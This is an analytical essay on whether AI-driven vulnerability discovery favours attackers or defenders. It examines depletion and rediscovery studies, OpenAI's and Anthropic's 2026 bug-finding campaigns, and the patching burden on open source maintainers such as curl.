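In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (April 2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues argued that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, although a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. They looked for evidence of AI use at each step of attack and defence. Criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, but most AI attacks on software existed only in research. Defenders used AI to detect threats but made little use of it for triage or repair. That last finding is already out of date, since AI-driven fixes are now routine in Linux development. The paper also recommends giving defenders early access, so someone who expects AI to favour attackers can still support one of the proposals for acceleration.

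In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) also expect attackers to gain in the short term, because AI makes attacks cheaper and sharply reduces the skill needed to carry them out.

Murphy and Stone raise a different objection, that theories of the balance assume defenders respond to danger by investing in security. This would matter even if AI improved attack and defence equally. Companies such as Google do invest, because security is essential to their business. But many others are what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, understaff their security teams and are slow to install patches. In a UK government survey the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

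This neglect made some commercial sense while skilled criminals were scarce, because an unremarkable company could expect to be left alone. AI makes such companies worth attacking. In the invented program, this amounts to raising the attacker's effort while the defender's stays the same. If the defender still finds 10 flaws and the attacker finds 90 instead of 10, the number of zero-days rises from 9 to 81 and doesn't later fall. Most of these companies, though, depend on suppliers to find flaws, and their own job is to install the fixes.

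That job went wrong at the credit agency Equifax. In March 2017 it learned of a critical flaw in a component of its web applications and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's equipment, but Equifax had not carried out the recommendations. Murphy and Stone think AI could have found the forgotten server, but someone would still have had to buy the tool, connect it to the company's systems and act on what it found.

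Murphy and Stone argue that companies usually spend more on security only after an attack, even if the danger was plain beforehand. They add that modernising old systems can take years, and that a wave of attacks would leave everyone competing for the same few specialists. Customers also bear much of the harm from a breach, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent one. The argument applies most strongly to organisations that maintain their own servers and old custom software. A small firm that uses well-run online services gets much of its protection from the supplier.

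### What happens when AI agents compete

Balassone and colleagues tested the claim that attackers have the advantage in 23 matches on a hacking-practice platform. Each team received an identical machine with security flaws and ran two agents. One defended the team's machine with full administrator access, and the other attacked the opponent's machine knowing only its network address. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

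Defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 team results, while attacking agents got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. But the defenders often broke something while making repairs, for instance by changing remote-login settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. They repaired a flaw and kept every service fully available in only 23.9% of cases. The share fell to 15.2% when success also required that the opponent never got in. Neither of these lower figures differed significantly from the attackers' success rate.

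The claim of near parity rests on this experiment, which is weaker evidence than the phrase suggests. With uptime counted, attackers led by 4.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 13.6-point lead for defenders to a 22.3-point lead for attackers. On the strictest measure, the interval reached a 29.7-point lead for attackers. Such a small experiment cannot distinguish equality from a substantial attacker advantage. People also had to redirect the agents at times, and some of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software that the paper recommends defenders adopt.

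The contest compared attack and defence under equal conditions, since both sides had the same model, the same kind of target and the same amount of time. The answer depended heavily on what counted as a successful defence. But the contest left out much of what matters in the theories. Outside it, attackers can choose the weakest of thousands of targets, and organisations may take months to install a fix. Defenders can also test software before releasing it and may have days to catch an intruder. Fifteen minutes on a machine built to contain flaws is also weak evidence of how well AI can find new ones in mature software such as Linux.

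### What the answer depends on

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, but the Equifax case shows that this is too generous to defenders. If the defender gets fixes installed in time for only a share *f* of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use *x*(1 − *fy*/*N*) flaws on average. Suppose *f* is one half in the invented program. The attacker can then use 37.5 flaws on average if each side finds 50, and 50 if each side finds all 100. The number never falls as both sides improve together. It would eventually fall only if defenders got more than half of their fixes installed in time, and even at 90% the attacker would have 10 usable flaws after both sides had found everything. The exact threshold is specific to this simple model, but the model shows why equal progress in finding flaws can keep helping attackers when repair is slow.

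The defenders' prospects also depend on whether existing flaws run out faster than new code adds more, and on how much the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlap. Early access helps mainly if defenders improve before attackers do. That seems possible for at least a while, since *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws disclosed by companies with early access to Mythos Preview. Faster frontier development improves attackers too, so for it to help, defenders need to be past the hump already or get past it quickly, and to install most of their fixes in time.

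Slayton's point about particular organisations also applies to *f*, which may be close to 1 for a browser that updates itself overnight and close to 0 for a server its owner has forgotten. The same advance in AI can therefore make the browser safer and the server easier to break into.

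## Does fixing flaws leave attackers with fewer?

Fixing a flaw hinders attackers only if they would otherwise have found it and can't easily replace it with another. Researchers call the shrinking of the supply of flaws "depletion", and they were debating it long before AI was used to find flaws.

If people find flaws in random order, the two conditions are closely linked. In a program with 100 flaws, two people who each find 20 will have about four in common, and fixing one person's 20 removes a fifth of what an attacker could find. In a program with 10,000 flaws, the same two people will almost never find the same one, and fixing 20 makes no noticeable difference. Frequent rediscovery is therefore a sign that the supply of flaws is small, but only if the order is random.

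### The case against looking for flaws

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether all the effort that went into finding flaws did any good. He considered someone who is the first to find a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting leads to a fix, but it also tells attackers about the flaw, and they can use it against everyone who is slow to install the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody else finds the flaw. If an attacker does find it, there is a period of secret attacks, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices. The flaw then becomes public and C_pub follows anyway. If *p* is the chance of rediscovery, reporting lowers the expected cost only when

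*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, for example, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery is above 50%. Rescorla's assumption that anyone who rediscovered a flaw would be an attacker already favoured reporting.

To estimate *p*, he needed to know whether finding flaws was using up the supply. If it was, people should have found fewer as the software aged. He took 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a US government index of disclosed vulnerabilities, and dated each from the release of the earliest version it affected. He looked separately at one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and could not confirm a decline in any of them. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Severe flaws declined no faster than minor ones.

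Pooling all the flaws did produce a decline, with a half-life of about 2.5 years. Rescorla regarded this as the most favourable estimate the data supported, because programs released late in the period had not existed long enough to have old flaws. Slow depletion didn't justify reporting flaws either. Even if someone would eventually find every flaw, reporting one now brings forward attacks that would otherwise come later, and most people prefer a later loss. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to be about 12% more harmful than discovery by a researcher for reporting to be worthwhile. Rescorla doubted that it was, because he expected administrators to notice secret attacks fairly soon.

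Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, said Rescorla's argument implied that once a company ships a version of its software, nobody can make that version more secure. Rescorla himself claimed less. His data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, but they did not show that the rate was constant, and his margins of error were very wide. He also limited his argument to the routine publication of new flaws of familiar kinds, and thought that work on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

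### The OpenBSD evidence

Rescorla's dates were unreliable because people who report a flaw often test only recent versions, so an index can make an old flaw look new. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter obtained better dates for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers publish a record of every change to the code. They used this record to trace each flaw to the version that introduced it, across fifteen versions and 7.5 years. Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 (62%) had been in the code since before the first version in the study.

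Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. A reliability model, which engineers use to predict how often a product will fail, estimated that people found one old flaw every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that they had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which implies that about 42 remained. But depletion was slow, as half of the old flaws that people did find took more than 2.6 years to find.

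Better dates cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. Ozment acknowledged in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) that making old flaws look new should make depletion seem faster. Rescorla had only about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat, which may have been too little to show a decline, but he had nearly seven for Windows NT and Solaris. Part of the difference probably comes from OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter chose it because its developers had long put security first, so it is closer to a best case than a typical one. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching, and reports can also fall because people lose interest.

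Later studies did not settle the question. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. *Software Security Economics*, by Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for the related program Tomcat, and found no sign that developers were running out of flaws to fix. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them, so the rate of fixing may depend more on how much effort goes into it than on how many flaws remain.

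In 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, roughly as old as the version with which Ozment and Schechter began their study. One flaw doesn't refute the trend they found. But they estimated how many flaws remained from the rate at which people were finding them with the methods of the time, so their estimate could not include flaws that those methods were bound to miss.

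### How often two people find the same flaw

Critics, including Cramer (2004) on the security mailing list Bugtraq, also disputed Rescorla's low estimate of rediscovery. Thor Simon wrote on another list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was "certainly an open question".

Ozment's 2005 paper was an early attempt to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. He used published reports and emails to check whether people credited with the same flaw in Microsoft's security bulletins had worked independently. Two larger studies followed in 2017. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, studied a private group's collection of secret exploits. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, studied reports of flaws in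 the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL.

| Study | Flaws studied | Share that someone else also found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with a credited finder, 2002–2004 | 7.7% before Microsoft released a patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret exploits, 2002–2016 | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Flaws in four widely used products | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

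The figure from Herr and colleagues replaces their earlier estimate of 15–20% rediscovery within a year, which Naked Security reported in July 2017 and people still quote.

Much of the difference between the two 2017 studies comes from whose flaws they counted. A group that wants its exploits to last has good reason to prefer obscure flaws, while researchers who report to a browser maker tend to converge on the same code. Ozment suggested that they converge because they use similar tools, the security-critical part of a product may be small, and they all look for more examples when they hear of a new type of mistake. This convergence would also explain why more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure.

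The length of time also matters, as Ablon stressed in her slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a Black Hat session on both studies. The secret exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. It also reported that severity did not predict how long an exploit lasted.

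Each study also misses some rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often a secret flaw became public, whereas critics of government stockpiling mostly worry about how often a hostile government or criminal finds the same flaw. Such a finder has a strong reason to keep the flaw secret. Counts of reports to vendors mostly stop once a fix is out, because nobody gets credit for reporting a flaw that the developers have already repaired. None of these figures directly measures *p* in Rescorla's formula, which is about attackers.

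### Linux and Firefox in 2026

OpenAI's two searches of Linux are the closest thing to a repeated AI search for flaws. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 exploitable flaws for $513,690, according to Enter.co. In October, a stronger model found 948, even though Linux developers had been fixing flaws in between, and the cost per flaw fell from about $3,100 to about $1,280. If equally capable searchers were using up a fixed supply of flaws, each further flaw should have cost more to find.

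Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

These results suggest that defenders are not close to finding all the flaws. They don't show that the supply is endless, because the searcher changed each time. In the Linux case, OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much, may have improved the system around the model, and searched a kernel that had changed since July. Google figures cited by Enter.co show disclosed vulnerabilities of all kinds rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but this is weak evidence about how many remain, because such totals rise whenever more people search.

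A better test would use the same model before and after the fixes. OpenAI could run GPT-5.6 Sol again, with July's budget, on a kernel that contains the fixes from both runs. If it found only 20 or 30 flaws instead of 166, the fixes would have removed most of the flaws that a model of that ability can find, even if a newer model could still find many more. Many attackers will be using something weaker than the newest model, so defenders can benefit without fixing every flaw if they fix the ones within attackers' reach before attackers get a more capable model.

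Hardening software may reduce the number of flaws attackers can use faster than fixing individual flaws does. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI's 21 root exploits for the adapted version of Google's hardened kernel were fewer than the 26 zero-day exploits of this kind that Google's bounty programme had accepted in 2026.

### Estimating how many Linux flaws remain

By the end of OpenAI's analysis, Linux developers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws, another 43 had patches waiting, and people were publicly reporting or discussing a further 299. If these groups don't overlap, other people already knew about 403 of the flaws, or about 43%. The share that others found independently would be lower if OpenAI's own early reports prompted any of the patches or discussion.

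Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. For Linux, OpenAI's 948 flaws are the first catch, and the comparable flaws that everyone else knew about are the second. If everyone else knew about *n* such flaws, the estimated total in the kernel is 948 × *n* / 403.

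The published figures do not include *n*. They give the number of flaws that both sides found, but not the number that other people found and OpenAI's agents missed. The answer depends heavily on *n*, as some invented values show.

| Flaws known to others (*n*) | Estimated total | Found by neither side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 403 | 948 | 0 |
| 500 | 1,176 | 131 |
| 1,000 | 2,352 | 807 |
| 2,000 | 4,705 | 2,160 |

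The kernel's maintainers or OpenAI could work out *n* by going through the privilege-escalation flaws that others reported or patched over the same period and checking which ones the agents missed.

Even then, the estimate would probably be too low. Capture-recapture assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 400 are easy to find and 600 are hard, and each side finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each side then finds 420 flaws, about 330 of which the other side also finds. The formula gives a total of about 535, little more than half the true number, because both sides find mostly the same easy flaws.

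Shared blind spots are a worse problem, because a flaw that neither side can find appears on neither list, so the overlap can't reveal it. Many Linux researchers now use AI models, some of them OpenAI's, and similar models may well miss similar flaws. The October run also covered only about 7% of the kernel's code and counted only flaws that give root access, so its overlap gives no estimate for the rest of the code or for other kinds of flaws.

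Freedom to Tinker offered a rule of thumb in 2004 of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of released code, which would mean more than 13,000 in a kernel of 40 million lines. The rule is old and rough, and much of the kernel's code can't be reached by an intruder on any one machine. Still, the October run found about one flaw per 3,000 lines of the code it covered, counting only one kind of flaw.

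### Why overlap cuts both ways

Frequent rediscovery strengthens the case for fixing flaws. In Rescorla's formula, the lower the chance of rediscovery (*p*), the more harmful secret attacks must be, relative to public ones, for reporting a flaw to be worthwhile. They must be about 17 times as harmful at Ablon and Bogart's one-year figure of 5.7%, about seven times at the 12.7% from Herr and colleagues, and about 1.4 times at 43%. The 43% figure includes many well-meaning finders, so it overstates how often attackers would find the same flaws. But Rescorla's view that *p* is close to zero is no longer plausible for software that many people are searching for flaws with AI.

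Overlap also makes it more dangerous to delay disclosure. Coordinated disclosure works best if nobody else finds the flaw while the maintainer prepares a fix. When CyberScoop reported the RAND figures in 2017, it highlighted the 0.87% chance that someone else would find a flaw within 90 days, the customary disclosure deadline. At that rate, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days carried little risk. But if other people already know about two-fifths of newly found flaws, some attackers may know about them too, and a long embargo mostly keeps the information from users who could protect themselves.

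A high overlap also means that each extra search by a defender achieves less than the number of flaws it finds suggests. Rescorla noted that if the finder of a flaw keeps quiet, either nobody finds it again, another researcher does, or an attacker does. A report prevents secret attacks only in the last case. The 403 Linux flaws that others already knew about would probably have been repaired without OpenAI, though a tested patch may have sped up the work. The other 545 were the run's distinctive contribution, but if nobody else had found them, they may be harder to find, in which case attackers were also less likely to find them soon. Repairs matter most for flaws that an attacker would have found before any other defender did, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

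Fixing flaws can also take away ones that attackers already have. Ablon and Bogart concluded from the long lives of secret exploits that the flaws behind them are probably old. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were also ten or twenty years old, and governments or brokers may already have had exploits for some of them. A fix that reaches users makes such an exploit worthless to its owner, who may have paid a lot for it. The size of this benefit is unknown because owners don't disclose which exploits they have lost.

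### New code adds new flaws

None of these estimates includes the flaws that new code adds. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 flaws were in code that developers added or changed after the study began. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the amount of code in a release and the number of flaws it introduced, though they had few releases to compare. The highest rate, 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines, was in a release that added encryption and key-exchange software. Such code may attract more scrutiny than most, so people may have found more of its flaws. Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

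Suppose a team fixes 100 flaws a year and adds 80 new ones, so its stock of unfixed flaws falls by 20. If AI doubles the amount of code the team writes and the number of flaws per line stays the same, the team adds 160 flaws a year and the stock grows by 60. To make the stock fall by 20 a year again, the team has to halve the number of flaws per line or fix 80 more flaws each year.

AI-written code could turn out better or worse than this. A model that reviews every change may catch mistakes that a tired colleague would miss. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software far more secure this way, though it sells these models. But a model that reviews its own code may overlook a mistake it made when writing it. An older, independent tool such as a fuzzer would then be useful because it searches for flaws differently.

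Catching flaws before release also avoids Rescorla's dilemma. No user is running the faulty version yet, so the fix gives attackers nothing to exploit and C_pub is zero. Leaving aside the cost of the work, any chance that an attacker would have found the flaw later then justifies the repair.

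## Can fixes be written as fast as flaws are found?

Finding a flaw in software that people already use protects nobody until someone writes a fix and a maintainer accepts it. Anthropic publishes the fullest record of how many findings lead to an accepted fix. Since late 2025 it has searched widely used open source programs with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and it counts the findings that reach each stage.

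### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by 22 May 2026. The lower rows of the table cover only flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Those that proved real | 1,587 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
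| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity. They agreed with the model's high or critical rating in 1,094 of the 1,752 cases.

Most of the drop happened before any maintainer was involved. People had yet to check 4,450 of the candidates that the model rated as serious, and another 827 confirmed serious flaws had yet to be reported. Dividing 75 by 23,019 therefore understates the maintainers' patching rate, because it counts candidates that no one had reported to them. They had patched 75, or 14%, of the 530 serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic had reported some of those 530 without a human check, because certain maintainers had asked for raw findings. It had sent out 1,129 raw findings, 175 of which the model rated as serious.

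Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many of the reports were still early in the customary 90-day period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for these fixes itself and was probably missing some. Finally, maintainers had too much to do, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably covers only the flaws that already had patches and so leaves out the slowest cases.

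If the 90-day period were the main reason, the share of patched flaws should have risen a good deal by the autumn. The dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports shows that maintainers had patched 6% of reported flaws of all severities in May (97 of 1,596) and 12% by 2 November (629 of 5,087). About seven in eight reports still had no known fix, and Anthropic's own queue had grown too. The outside firms had by then confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through the checked route. Some of the difference is repeats and flaws that were already known, but Anthropic says it is also holding many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report.

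The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusted the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic's public ledger partly meets this objection. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. It releases the description when the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text.

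### What VulnCheck found in the ledger

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, audited the ledger on 9 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings. Of these, 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. It also reports 419 withdrawn findings and more than 1,600 duplicates. Garrity called the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws matter, so, like Anthropic, it has a commercial interest in the subject.

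In *Glasswing* (2026), the German writer Patrick Cornelißen compared the audit with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the individual numbers were right but that 217 was the wrong measure of fixes. That figure counts ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and hides each flaw's identity until its disclosure period ends, which may be why the "fixed" label lags.

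Two months earlier, Garrity (2026) had noticed the same mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, with 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched about 208 more flaws between the two audits instead of 15. VulnCheck's own list of 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic is also about twice as long as the ledger's list of fixes.

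The audit also misreads the rise in duplicates from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, and explains that Anthropic marked many of these repeats in the November update, so the increase came from late record-keeping. Maintainers may still have lost time, because Anthropic had already reported many of the repeats to them. Garrity's September audit has better evidence for his worry about delay, since it lists 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

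Even with the higher count of fixes, the backlog is large. Part of it consists of recently reported flaws that nobody has had time to fix, since the number of reported flaws in the ledger roughly doubled between the two audits. Anthropic could show how much this matters by publishing what share of the flaws reported more than 90 days ago have been patched.

The audit also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives. This rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. A finding counts as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. The rate is therefore a fair measure of how often the reported bugs are real, but it is a poor guide to how many urgent repairs are waiting.

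Severity ratings are less reliable. Among ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The real disagreement may be wider, because maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, which they seldom do for reports they have dismissed. If nearly every report is rated high or critical, the rating doesn't help maintainers decide what to fix first.

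### Owners who fix their own code

Anthropic's figure for its partners in Project Glasswing is much larger. These companies and other organisations, which use its models mostly on their own software, reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the total comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and that fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had patched. The ledger can't fill that gap, because it covers only the open source flaws that Anthropic reports itself.

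A company that finds flaws in its own code knows how the program is meant to work and can tell paid staff to fix them, so it doesn't have to persuade a stranger to act. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used the model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own code. Microsoft's monthly update for July repaired a record 622 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Large firms can therefore produce fixes quickly, but nobody can tell whether they are keeping up without knowing how many flaws they have left open.

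Linux suggests that an open source project can move quickly too. AI-driven fixes are already routine there. By the end of OpenAI's October analysis, kernel developers had finished or pending patches for 104 of the 948 flaws. But that is only 11% of the list, and the figures don't show how long a typical repair took. Linux also has far more developers than PHP, many of them paid by companies that depend on the kernel. It is good evidence that a well-staffed project can handle a steady stream of AI findings, but weaker evidence that one could handle a thousand at once.

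### Who checks the reports?

Most projects have fewer people, and Anthropic is not the only one reporting flaws to them. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open source projects, described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models, in a message quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026). The lead developer of curl, a tool and code library that many other programs use to transfer data, said security reports to the project had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council.

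Anthropic's usual policy is to have people review each report first, and to send reports at a pace maintainers can handle. In October it introduced an alternative called OSS Scanner, because it could not check findings as fast as its models produced them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by then and reviewed about 6,000. Projects that join the scanner get free, repeated scans, and the findings go straight to them without human review. This removes the queue at Anthropic by shifting the checking to maintainers.

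Anthropic does limit the burden on maintainers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) says that the service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have time for more. Projects can pause the reports, and unchecked findings have no mandatory 90-day deadline. In a trial of an early version, professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said the reports his team received from Anthropic were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

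The curl team had a worse experience. It joined the scanner in late October and received 45 reports in one email on 5 November. VulnCheck cited an early count of the 34 reports that were then public. The team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet assessed the other nine. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, later reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all, and one as completely wrong.

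The accuracy of these reports depends on what counts as correct. Forty-one of the 45 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the rate that Anthropic claims for its reviewed findings, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The scanner rated 44 of the flaws as low severity and one as medium. Other projects may get more serious findings, because the curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability and few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl.

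Even so, the team had to read every report to learn that most could wait. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to ease the load on his colleagues, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. He also pointed out that refusing the scan might not have saved much work, because someone else with a capable model would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

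The flood of reports had already changed how curl handles flaws. Since 26 October, Cornelißen notes, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. Anyone can now help check them or propose a fix, and the team no longer has to keep them secret. But curl has given up coordinated disclosure for flaws it considers minor, and attackers can read the reports too. This seems a reasonable trade-off for the flaws in Anthropic's batch, though it depends on people rating severity correctly before they post their reports.

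Checking flaws before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's small AI-assisted search has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and each report comes with a second check and a proof that the maintainer can follow. He says that 80% now have fixes. He is describing his own programme, and an average of eight reports per project is far easier to absorb than 45 in one morning. Still, his account supports Anthropic's view that careful checking is the scarce resource, and it suggests that maintainers respond well when someone else does the checking.

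### Do AI-written patches remove the bottleneck?

A large number of findings would be much less of a problem if models could also write the fixes. Many of the 45 reports to curl came with a proposed patch. Stenberg says a few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote.

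Agents can automate much of the testing of a patch. An agent can run the original exploit against the repaired program, then run the project's existing tests to check whether the patch broke anything else. But tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and they can't establish what the program is supposed to do. The one completely wrong report to curl described the safe behaviour as the flaw, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. If an agent had written a test based on the same misunderstanding, the test would have passed.

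A person therefore usually decides whether to accept a patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that a human must review and approve every patch Claude Security suggests. Maintainers also have to watch for sabotage. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* describes the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, which could have given hackers administrative control over millions of systems. The person who planted it had spent years earning the project's trust. Such an attack would be much easier against a project that accepted patches without reading them.

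A simple calculation shows how much AI-written patches can save. Suppose a project receives *R* reports, each takes *c* hours to check, a share *v* of them needs a repair, and each repair takes *p* hours of human work. The total is

*R* × (*c* + *v* × *p*) hours.

Of curl's 45 reports, 41 identified real problems. If, to use invented figures, checking each report takes two hours and fixing each real problem takes four, the batch takes 254 hours. If AI drafts the patches and people need only one hour to review each, the total falls to 131 hours. But checking reports is now more than two-thirds of the work, and if the number of reports doubles, the total rises to 262 hours, which is more than the original 254.

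Cutting each check to half an hour would bring the original batch down to about 64 hours. This is why Arapov's point about working exploits matters, and why inflated severity ratings waste time. A project can also save time by leaving minor bugs for later. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had brought forward its October release after one report of a significant flaw, and planned to ship that fix together with 21 less serious ones. Projects with too few people to tell which reports need urgent fixes are most at risk.

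Stronger models will probably write better patches and make fewer false claims, which is an argument for faster AI development. But they also find more flaws, as OpenAI's two Linux runs showed, so the backlog shrinks only if the human time needed per report falls faster than the number of reports rises. So far, the number of findings has grown faster than maintainers' ability to deal with them. Companies that run their own online services may catch up sooner, since they can reverse a bad patch within minutes. Maintainers of a library built into other people's products can't, so they have more reason to insist on careful review.

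### What the laboratories have given maintainers

By August 2026 Anthropic had donated $4 million to open source security organisations and promised $35 million in credits for using Claude. The credits are for groups that help maintainers patch flaws, automate scanning and repair, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. OpenAI supplies security engineers through Patch the Planet.

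The engineers come closest to what maintainers say they lack. Anthropic's cash donations are small relative to the number of projects it reports flaws to. It gave the $4 million to security organisations, but if the money were divided equally among the 680 projects on its dashboard, each would get about $5,900, enough to pay one engineer for a few weeks at most. The credits have a much higher face value, but they pay for computing, not wages. They can buy automated checks and draft patches, which would save some time. But Anthropic can use its own models as much as it likes, and it still describes human review as "the rate limiting step" in its own programme.

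## Are fixes installed before attackers can use them?

A fix can help attackers as soon as they can see it, well before most users have installed it. An attacker who compares the old code with the new learns which part was faulty and what the developers thought was wrong with it, without searching the whole program. Rescorla called the harm from the attacks that follow C_pub.

In open source software, the patch gap usually has two parts. The first runs from when developers add the fix to the public code until they test and release a version that contains it. During this time, even careful users can't get the fix by updating. The second part runs from the release until the user installs it. Companies that keep their code private mostly avoid the first part, but not the second.

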